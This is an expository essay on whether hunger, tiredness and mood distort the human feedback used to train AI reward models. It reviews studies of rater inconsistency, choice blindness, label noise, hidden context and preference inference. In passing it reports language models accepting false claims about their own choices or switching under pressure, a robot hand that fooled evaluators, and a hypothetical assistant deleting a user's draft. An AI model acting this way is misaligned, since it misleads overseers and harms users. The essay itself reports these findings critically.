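The experiments on hunger and tiredness put people into a particular state and looked for a change in their answers. Engineers usually can't detect such a change in the data they use to train AI systems, because each person judges each item only once. A simple check is test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If people's answers barely change from one day to the next, passing states can have little effect on them, unless people were in the same state each time. If the answers do change, passing states may be the cause, but so may carelessness, learning or the lack of a firm opinion.

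Three studies published in 2026 show that judgements are unstable. None of them measured hunger, mood or tiredness, so they do not show that passing states cause the instability.

### Preferences that form during the answer

Elicitation usually assumes that people already have preferences and report them more or less accurately. But many psychologists argue that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind. They call this a constructed preference.

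The classic evidence that people's judgements are inconsistent is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose Ana can have one of two bets. The first gives her a 90% chance of €10 and the second a 10% chance of €90, so both pay €9 on average. If she chooses between them, she takes the safer bet. But if she names the lowest price at which she would sell each, she asks €8 for the safer bet and €15 for the riskier one. Many people in experiments answer like this. The usual explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think about their chance of winning.

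No single reward function fits both of Ana's answers. An assistant that asked her to choose between the bets would rank the safer bet first, and an assistant that asked her to price them would rank the riskier bet first, even if she answered both questions within a minute and felt the same throughout. People can therefore contradict themselves without any change in their state of mind.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give only because someone asked, when they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same question months apart were close to random on some political issues. A constructed preference still contains some information about what the person wants, while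 a non-attitude contains none. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable.

If people construct their preferences from what comes to mind when they are asked, passing states could affect their judgements by changing what comes to mind. The hungry participants in Hamburg, who looked more at photographs of food and less at its nutritional grade, may be an example.

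### The same patients, several days apart

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran the most direct test. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They gave eight facts about each patient, such as how many years of life the transplant would add, how many children depended on the patient, and how much the patient used to drink. Participants made 60 of these choices in each session. Each session took about 22 minutes, and about 45 hours passed between sessions, according to the paper's extended version (2025).

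Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the facts and varied which patient was on the left, so people wouldn't recognise the pairs. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of these completed all five. The 404 people therefore judged each repeated pair between six and ten times.

For each pair of patients, the researchers measured how often a person departed from their usual choice. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. This measure makes people look more consistent than comparing two of their answers would. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about a third of the time.

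People changed their answers more often when the decision was close, when they took more of the facts into account, and when they took longer to decide. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more changes in close decisions even if preferences stay fixed, and a difference in reward of 1.4 would produce a rate of 20%.

To look for real change, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. They used pairs of these models to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random cases, and scored how well the two models agreed:

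(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agreed on 80% of cases and chance alone would produce 50%, the score would be 0.6. Scores were lower for sessions further apart, which would not happen if the answers were purely random. But the correlation with time was only −0.12, so a gap of a few days explains very little of the disagreement.

Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people with stable answers and stable models, 153 who were unstable in both respects, and 104 who were stable in only one. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points.

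Part of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can predict random answers. But for the unstable group, networks trained on one session also tended to become less accurate over later sessions, as they would if people's preferences were changing. The decline was clear for networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and fell just short of statistical significance for those trained on the second.

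### Tired, or surer of what they want?

People who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and considered only what mattered most to them, or that they may have worked out what they thought and no longer needed the other facts.

If participants were tired, a system should probably follow their earlier answers, and if their preferences had settled, it should follow the later ones. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the choices alone can't show which is right, just as Ana's couldn't show whether she had forgotten about health or cared less about it. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked participants about their strategies only at the end of the fifth session, and the extended version of the paper lists no questions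 about hunger, mood or tiredness.

Ordinary tiredness should build up within a 22-minute session and wear off over the next two days, so a trend that continues across sessions looks more like preferences becoming more settled, or boredom with the whole study.

The repeated pairs could also help to test whether passing states of mind affect people's answers. If these states caused many of the changes, a person's two answers within a session should match more often than answers from different sessions. The researchers collected the data for this comparison, but their stability measure pools the answers from all sessions.

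### One greeting, three scores

Choosing between kidney patients is hard and unfamiliar, so people might be more consistent when they judge chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to complete a survey and talk to chatbots. Participants rated the chatbots' answers with a slider that ran from "terrible" to "perfect", without seeing the score from 1 to 100 that it produced. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to chatbots for harmfulness, from 0 to 100, in *PluriHarms*.

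Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs.

These figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are. The PluriHarms ratings cover only seven pairs of requests, and four of these differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic a description of animal cruelty was meant to be. In PRISM, 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved chatbot answers that weren't identical, so people may have liked one better. The 56.4% figure seems to come from a larger set of about 44,000 pairs described in the paper's appendix. Participants saw up to four answers to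 each opening prompt, so most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt, which even a perfectly consistent person would score differently.

Better evidence comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that make the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for instructions on running a nuclear reactor dangerously at 100, and a reworded version at 0. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for the reactor requests, but in only 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

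Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the reasons for such differences in 44 PRISM cases where the same person had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | What they think happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
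| Constructed preference | The person judged the answer by different standards each time | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cared but hadn't made up their mind | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

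The table doesn't show how common each type is in feedback data, because the sample is small and contains only cases that were already inconsistent. The sorting also depended on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

Some of the 44 cases may not involve separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model together, and the two could be identical. If they gave identical answers different scores, a change in hunger or mood couldn't explain the difference. Scores may also depend on the other answers on the screen, since a plain greeting might look poor beside a warmer one.

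A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on wording and topic, and also appear among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. This is a good argument against blaming a few careless people. But anyone's attention can lapse on a dull item and return for the next, and a bored rater who moves the slider carelessly after a greeting looks exactly like one with no preference.

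### Removing the inconsistent raters

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues argue from this that the raters' errors don't cancel out when many ratings are averaged, as random errors tend to. They say that removing the inconsistent raters would shift the average by 13.2 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

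They also simulated the small panels that developers often use, repeatedly drawing five raters and labelling a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the paper's summary, removing the inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the verdicts. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the summary's figure. If so, removing the inconsistent raters would change only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%, and removing a random half might change some of these too.

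The measure of consistency also has a problem. It divides the variance of a person's ratings on a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance in random selections of that person's ratings, and a high result counts as inconsistent. But requests on the same topic can differ greatly, because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from innocent to clearly dangerous. A careful rater who told these apart could look less consistent than someone who condemned every request that mentioned self-harm. This might also help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores.

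Ghafouri and colleagues answer several other objections:

- **A better statistical model could absorb the noise.** They reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. Developers should discard non-attitudes, while a constructed preference can still be informative if the wording stays the same.
- **Checking consistency costs too much.** They think that repeating a small share of the questions would already help.
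- **Human feedback is becoming less important.** They accept that this may happen, but point out that developers still rely on it for safety training and personalisation.

They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether removing inconsistent ratings would produce better reward models.

### Choices that people didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answers. Psychologists call the failure to notice such changes "choice blindness". In the original 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly gave them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

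Wu asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, it showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". In 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, the person gave no sign in their written reason that they had noticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 people gave no such sign in any of their four swaps.

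People may still have had a preference. In 69 cases, the reason they wrote fitted the answer they had originally chosen, although that answer was no longer on the screen. In 42 cases it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Some people who had never objected to a swap also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same choice again, so the experiment doesn't measure test-retest consistency. People may have had a clear preference and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Still, in earlier experiments, swaps shifted people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions, which suggests that swaps can change what people want.

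AI models now do some of this judging, and they can be inconsistent too. Wu told 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead urged the models to reconsider a choice, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

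Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. The training data were 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, each labelled with the answer a person preferred. Wu reversed some of the labels at random, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the resulting data, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. The reward signal was the average difference between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 32.6%.

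Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred answer got the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Ana's lunches show how this can happen. After eating, she picks the salad over the burger 62% of the time, which implies a difference in reward of 0.49. Suppose her assistant records a random 20% of her answers the wrong way round. It will see her choose the salad 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 57% of the time, and compute a difference of 0.29. The difference is smaller, but the salad still comes first. In general, if a share e of the answers is reversed at random, a probability P becomes

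e + (1 − 2e) · P,

which stays on the same side of 50% until half of the answers are wrong.

A weaker signal still leads to worse results. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best one, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The reward model trained with half of the labels reversed did no better than picking at random. But its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to pick from, so it appeared to be working.

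The swapped choices don't measure how many labels are wrong in practice, so we can't compare the 91% with the 16.3% or 32.6%. Hunger would also cause a different kind of error, because it pushes answers in one direction. When Ana is hungry, she picks the salad only 15% of the time. If she gave slightly more than a quarter of her recorded answers while hungry, the assistant would rank the burger first, whereas random reversals would have to affect half of her answers to change the ranking.

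Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels for which the two answers were closest in reward, the signal almost vanished, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. This is a concern if passing states do affect raters, because close decisions are the ones that a small shift in weights can reverse.

### Do researchers record how raters feel?

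Li, Mire and colleagues collected 31 measures of each PluriHarms rater, from education to empathy, but these describe lasting traits rather than passing states. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. We would expect this result if passing states caused the inconsistency, but also if unclear questions did.

Recent work on raters' states doesn't seem to measure them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters' psychological states bias the preferences from which reward models learn. It draws on the theory behind Schwarz and Clore's study of rainy days, that people treat their feelings as information. The proposed audit looks for emotional patterns in a model's answers that vary with the type of prompt. But differences in a model's earlier training could also produce such patterns, as the paper acknowledges,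 so finding them wouldn't show that raters' moods were responsible.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a program that considers raters' mood and fatigue when choosing who should label an item. The paper tests the program only on simulated raters, whose moods vary over two working days and whose fatigue rises after a set number of labels. These patterns are assumptions, so the simulation can't show how mood and fatigue affect real people.

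A study like the one on kidney patients could fill this gap by asking people at the start of each session how hungry, tired and cheerful they were. Researchers could then check whether people changed their answers more often when their state had changed. Without such records, researchers can't tell whether passing states account for almost none of the changed answers or a large share of them.

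## Can more data or a better model separate lasting preferences from passing states?

Suppose Ana's assistant asks her "salad or burger?" many times without recording whether she has eaten. She picks the salad 62% of the time when she has eaten and 15% when she is hungry. If the assistant asks half of the questions in each state, she picks the salad 39% of the time overall. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.39/0.61), or about −0.45, so the assistant ranks the burger first.

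The real differences are 0.5 after eating and −1.7 when hungry. The estimate matches neither of these, nor their average of −0.6. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it still doesn't describe Ana in either state. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.86 to −0.05 with 100 answers, and from −0.49 to −0.41 with 10,000.

The ranking also depends on when the assistant asks. The burger ranks first if the woman is hungry for more than about 26% of the questions, so two assistants that ask her the same question at different hours could learn opposite rankings.

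### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the general problem of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data given to the model. Their examples include who the rater was and the day of the week. Unrecorded hunger also fits the definition.

They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks the options by Borda count, a rule better known from voting. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people pick it over each option on the list, with a comparison against itself counted as 0.5. The reason lies in how the model fits the data. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, which means that for every option a,

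Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c),

where both sums run over all the other options c. The right side measures how often a actually wins, and the left side how often the model expects it to win. Since the left side grows with r(a), options that win more often get higher rewards. The proof assumes that the researcher has unlimited data and asks about every pair equally often.

Their three-option example shows how odd the result can be. If the options are lunches, Ana always picks whichever meal is worth more to her at that moment, but how much each meal is worth to her depends on her state.

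| Meal | Value to Ana | Average value | How often it wins | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramen | 10 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 60% against each rival | 0.57 |
| Omelette | 3 in 90% of cases, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 40% against ramen, 90% against toast | 0.60 |
| Toast | Always 2 | 2.0 | 40% against ramen, 10% against omelette | 0.33 |

Ramen has the highest average value and beats both the omelette and toast most of the time. The model still ranks the omelette first because the omelette beats toast so often.

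So the ranking of two meals can depend on what else is on the list. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people, which also applies to one person in two equally common states. Option A is worth 6 in one state and 3 in the other, while option B is worth 1 and 9. B is better on average and narrowly ranks first. Adding option C, which is worth 2 in both states and is the favourite in neither, moves A ahead of B. If Ana had one fixed reward function and answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, adding a meal could not change the order of the other two.

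Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the model ranks options by their average value if the context shifts each option's value independently and with the same spread. Random moment-to-moment noise might meet these conditions, but hunger doesn't, because it lowers the salad's value while raising the burger's.

A better way of analysing the comparisons wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose toast is always worth 0, and ramen is worth 3 half of the time and −1 otherwise. Ana picks ramen in half of the comparisons. She would do the same if ramen were worth 1 half of the time and −3 otherwise, but its average value is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Numerical ratings would distinguish the two cases, since fitting them by least squares recovers the average. But this only works if a 7 means the same thing every time, and people's ratings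 often drift.

Skipping the reward model doesn't help either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same aggregation problem, since it still fits a difference in implicit reward.

### Looking for the hidden states

Perhaps a program could detect Ana's two states without being told about them. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward function with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden group of raters, and the researcher chooses the number of groups. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's reward function from a handful of their comparisons. Both methods were designed for differences between people, but Ana's assistant could adapt the idea by treating her as a new person at the start of each session.

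*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two explanations of people's disagreement predict the same anonymous choices between two options, no number of those choices can distinguish the explanations. For example, if Ana is hungry for a quarter of the questions, she picks the salad 50.5% of the time, the same rate as someone who always very slightly prefers the salad. Yet Ana's average reward is higher for the burger, while the other person's is higher for the salad.

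Asking twice in one session gives the assistant more information. If Ana is hungry in half of the sessions, she picks the salad both times in 21% of all sessions. Someone who always had a 39% chance of picking it would do so in only 15%. However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of repetitions per user, two populations can produce identical data but have opposite rankings by average reward. The proof is about different users, but one person's sessions have the same structure.

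*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result: pairwise choices from a mixed group can't identify the hidden types, and rankings of three or more options are necessary. A ranking helps because it shows which preferences occur together in the same person, or in Ana's case in the same state. A mixture model will still produce two reward functions from pairwise data, but how it divides Ana's answers between them may depend more on its assumptions than on her states of mind.

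A more modest aim is to detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a network that gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, and calculated how much of the variation in reward the options explain. In their dataset, some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. In one version of the network, the options explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harm data, but only 53% when they combined the two without labels.

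The ranges also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the network, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13% and was only slightly less accurate on helpfulness. But carelessness also widens the ranges, so Ana's assistant can't use them to tell whether hunger is responsible.

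### Is it a want or a mistake?

Even if the assistant knew exactly what Ana chooses in every state, it would still have to decide whether hunger changes what she wants or makes her choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't show which is true.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. If π is the person's behaviour, p and R fit when p(R) = π. Any reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, so every reward function is compatible with everything a person does.

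Suppose Ana always orders the salad after eating and the burger when hungry. All of these accounts predict her orders equally well.

| What Ana wants | How well she chooses |
|---|---|
| The salad, always | Well after eating, badly when hungry |
| The burger, always | Well when hungry, badly after eating |
| Whichever meal she orders in each state | Always well |
| Whichever meal she doesn't order in each state | Always badly |
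| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post on the same argument, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch might override the machine's preferences, release it from a constraint, or change its preferences. The machine behaves the same way in all three cases, just as Ana does in the first three rows of the table.

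When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring a person's reward function if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and how the person makes choices based on it.

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. This takes one short step, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
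2. Another short program can turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as a fixed habit with no wants. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing a sensible explanation takes two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. The person then wants the opposite of what we thought and always fails to get it, and this account is about as simple as the sensible one.

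They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. This is a conjecture, and the proof of the rest depends on a programming language in which the steps above are short.

If the assistant asks Ana which of her orders was the mistake, her reply helps only if we assume that she knows the answer and gives it honestly, because the reply is more behaviour that a planner can account for. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values.

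### What people assume about each other

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what someone could plausibly want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For example, nobody would think that Ana hates every meal she orders. An engineer can build such assumptions into a program, so the proof doesn't make the task hopeless. But somebody has to choose them, because the program can't learn them from observation alone.

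Common sense can rule out the absurd rows of the table, but it doesn't settle the case of hunger. Most people would probably agree that today's hunger shouldn't affect Ana's choice of lunch for next Tuesday, but they could still disagree about which of her two conflicting answers is mistaken. A dietitian might trust the answer Ana gave after eating, while a friend who thinks she diets too much might trust the one she gave when hungry.

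A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggests assuming that people learn from experience. If a toddler chooses between a cupcake and a cricket fifty times and ends up reliably eating the cupcake, we can conclude that the toddler prefers it. This seems reasonable for lunch, and Ana's assistant could look for orders she gives up over time. But experience doesn't correct every error. The office workers in Amsterdam had presumably lived through thousands of hungry afternoons, and their hunger still affected the snacks they chose for the following week.

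Another commenter asks whether the framework applies at all, since nobody asks what a retractable pen wants when its tip goes in and out. This objection is stronger than it may sound, because many psychologists think people construct their preferences on the spot. If Ana does this, there may be no lasting reward function behind her answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking beyond behaviour to the process that produces it. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose it to flatter her opponent, and the call looks the same either way. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she expected to win. The eye-tracking in Hamburg gives a little of this kind of information about people, but it can't show whether hungry participants overlooked health by mistake or had stopped caring about it.

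### Programs that allow for biases

One practical approach is to build the mistakes people make into the program. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models people as multiplying a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it is available now but only 2.5 if it is three steps away. Some people don't foresee that a nearby treat will tempt them, while others do and take a detour to avoid it.

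Evans and colleagues' program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, given where a person walked. In one test, somebody went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a long way round to the café. A program that did not account for temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts, but this one gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

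Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, 27 of whom also thought the person preferred the café. The researchers see this as support for the program, but it is close to an even split. A separate experiment with 120 participants gives better evidence that people share assumptions about temptation. Participants who had already seen signs that someone preferred the café rated temptation as the most plausible reason for a stop at the doughnut shop.

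A program that assumes people make the wrong kinds of mistakes can get their preferences badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks to write a paper, underestimates how long it will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. A program that accounted only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

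Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the mistakes from data. They simulated people walking through mazes to reach rewards, including some who were impatient, some who were overconfident and some who acted partly at random. They used a neural network to model how these people planned, and a program adjusted the network and the rewards until together they reproduced the walks. They then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

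| What the program assumed | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| People make no mistakes | 67% |
| People make random mistakes | 80% |
| People are nearly perfect, and it can learn their mistakes | 86% |
| It knows what people want in most of the mazes | 90% |
| Nothing about how well people choose | 3% |

The program in the last row predicted people's moves in new mazes better than any of the others, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a blog post on inferring hidden quantities, suggests trusting an inferred value if it leads to good predictions in a wide variety of situations. The new mazes offered at least some variety because their walls were in different places, so this test can endorse bad rewards too.

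Using a neural network as the planner instead of an exact one also lowered the share of the reward recovered, from 98% to about 87% for simulated people who made no mistakes. Better networks should narrow this gap, but they wouldn't fix the failure in the last row, which occurs because the data fit many reward functions.

A bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone walking near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the route. An optimist heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is. Hunger may similarly make Ana's tastes easier to learn, because it exaggerates the influence of taste, but the assistant would need to know that she was hungry.

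In more recent work, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model what evaluators believe. They discuss an experiment in which people approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. A program given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping the ball. Lang and Forré work out when knowing a person's beliefs is enough to recover their values. Roughly, what the person sees must vary enough to separate all the features they care about. They admit that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest that large AI models might supply a good enough substitute. Their theory accounts for what people believe but takes what they want as fixed, so it would not correct for the effects of hunger.

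### Inferring the state behind the behaviour

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that most algorithms trained on human behaviour need some theory of the mind behind it. They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so used to buy only small bags. The pantry orders larger and larger bags. Its predictions are correct, because the owner eats them all, but the owner wishes it would stop.

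They compare the task to sonar. Converting the time an echo takes to return into a distance requires the physics of sound in water, and recording more echoes doesn't replace the physics. Likewise, more data on what people eat improves predictions of what they will eat but doesn't show what they want.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best evidence is an audit of Facebook. The feed gave lower rankings to posts from friends outside the user's own ethnic group, even after the researchers controlled for how interested users were in the posts. When asked directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people seem to consider more carefully, didn't show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions.

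They recommend comparing several kinds of behaviour, because a gap between hasty and careful choices shows where a simple prediction is likely to mislead. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users carefully and using the results to interpret everyone else's clicks. Ana's assistant could similarly ask her a few questions at a quiet moment and compare her answers with her receipts. Even an imperfect correction can help. Search engines improved after researchers allowed for people's habit of clicking on whatever is at the top.

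But their proposal also makes a normative assumption. They define "preferences" as what people would choose if they decided more consciously and deliberately, and they doubt that anyone can measure true preferences. This definition works for the Doritos, but it helps less if Ana thinks hard about lunch while hungry and still wants the burger. They also acknowledge that most of the mathematical models needed for such corrections don't exist yet.

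Often the necessary data don't exist either. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, and say they know of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that takes fatigue into account. Developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. The study of Swedish nurses gives reason to doubt that fatigue always has such a large effect, but it was possible only because the records showed when each nurse had started work.

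### What recording the state makes possible

If the assistant records whether Ana has eaten, it can replace its meaningless estimate of −0.45 with a correct estimate for each state, 0.5 and −1.7. If it also records what state she will be in when the food arrives, it can start to correct her answers.

Suppose the question is about tomorrow's lunch, and Ana has the projection bias described earlier, with α = 0.4. The table shows how much more she says the salad is worth than the burger.

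| State when answering | Will have eaten before the meal | Will be hungry at the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Has eaten | 0.50 | −0.82 |
| Hungry | −0.38 | −1.70 |

The assistant can calculate α the same way as for the Amsterdam snacks, again assuming that she predicts correctly when the two states match. When she was asked about a meal at which she won't be hungry, her present hunger moved her answer from 0.50 to −0.38. An answer based entirely on that hunger would have been −1.70, so α is 0.88/2.20, or 0.4. The assistant can then correct answers she gives while hungry. Here, her hunger contributes 0.4 × (−1.70), or −0.68, to the −0.38. Removing it leaves 0.30, and dividing by 1 − α, or 0.6, gives 0.50, the answer she would have given after eating.

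This subtracts the effect of Ana's state, but it takes a lot of data. With 100 answers for each of the three numbers in the calculation, the 95% confidence interval for α would run from about 0.17 to 0.63. The assistant could ask fewer questions by combining answers about many meals, but it would have to spread the questions over several sessions to reach Ana in both states. Anything it didn't record, such as her mood, would remain hidden context.

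The correction also relies on answers being correct when the states match. In Amsterdam, many people switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack even when they were in the same state both times. Someone who sees that switch as giving in to temptation would not use the answer given just before eating as the standard, and would calculate a different correction from the same data.

*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests that the right standard for a person's welfare depends on why their preferences changed. The earlier preferences seem the better guide if the person gave in to temptation, and the later ones if they fell ill or had a child. A record of Ana's meals can show that her answers change with hunger, but not whether hunger is more like temptation or more like illness or having a child. The record therefore can't settle which state the assistant should follow.

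Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that algorithms act as thought partners and help people work out what they want on reflection. Ana could then decide which of her answers to keep, although her decision might also depend on whether she was hungry or fed when she made it.

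## How can questions be asked so that passing states matter less?

Ana can't set aside her own state when deciding which of her answers to keep, but her assistant can choose when to ask, what to ask and how to word it. Many of the remedies researchers suggest take little effort. Hardly anyone has directly tested whether they reduce the effects of hunger, tiredness or mood, so most of the evidence comes from work on inconsistency in general.

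### Spreading questions over several sessions

Suppose each rating Ana gives the salad has three parts: its lasting value to her, a shift caused by her state that stays the same for a whole session, and a random error that is new each time. The shifts have a variance of 1 (the average squared distance from the mean) and the errors a variance of 4. If the assistant averages n ratings, spread evenly over k sessions, the average has a variance of

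1/k + 4/n.

Extra ratings in the same session reduce only the second term.

| Plan | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 100 ratings in one session | 1.04 |
| 5 ratings, one in each of five sessions | 1.00 |
| 100 ratings, ten in each of ten sessions | 0.14 |
| 100 ratings, one in each of 100 sessions | 0.05 |

Five ratings on five different days are slightly better than 100 in one sitting. But each session interrupts Ana. If an interruption bothers her as much as four questions do, the least burdensome plan is to ask √(4 × 4/1) = 4 questions per session. The first 4 is the burden of an interruption, measured in questions, and 4/1 is the ratio of the two variances. People also drop out, as many did in the study of kidney patients.

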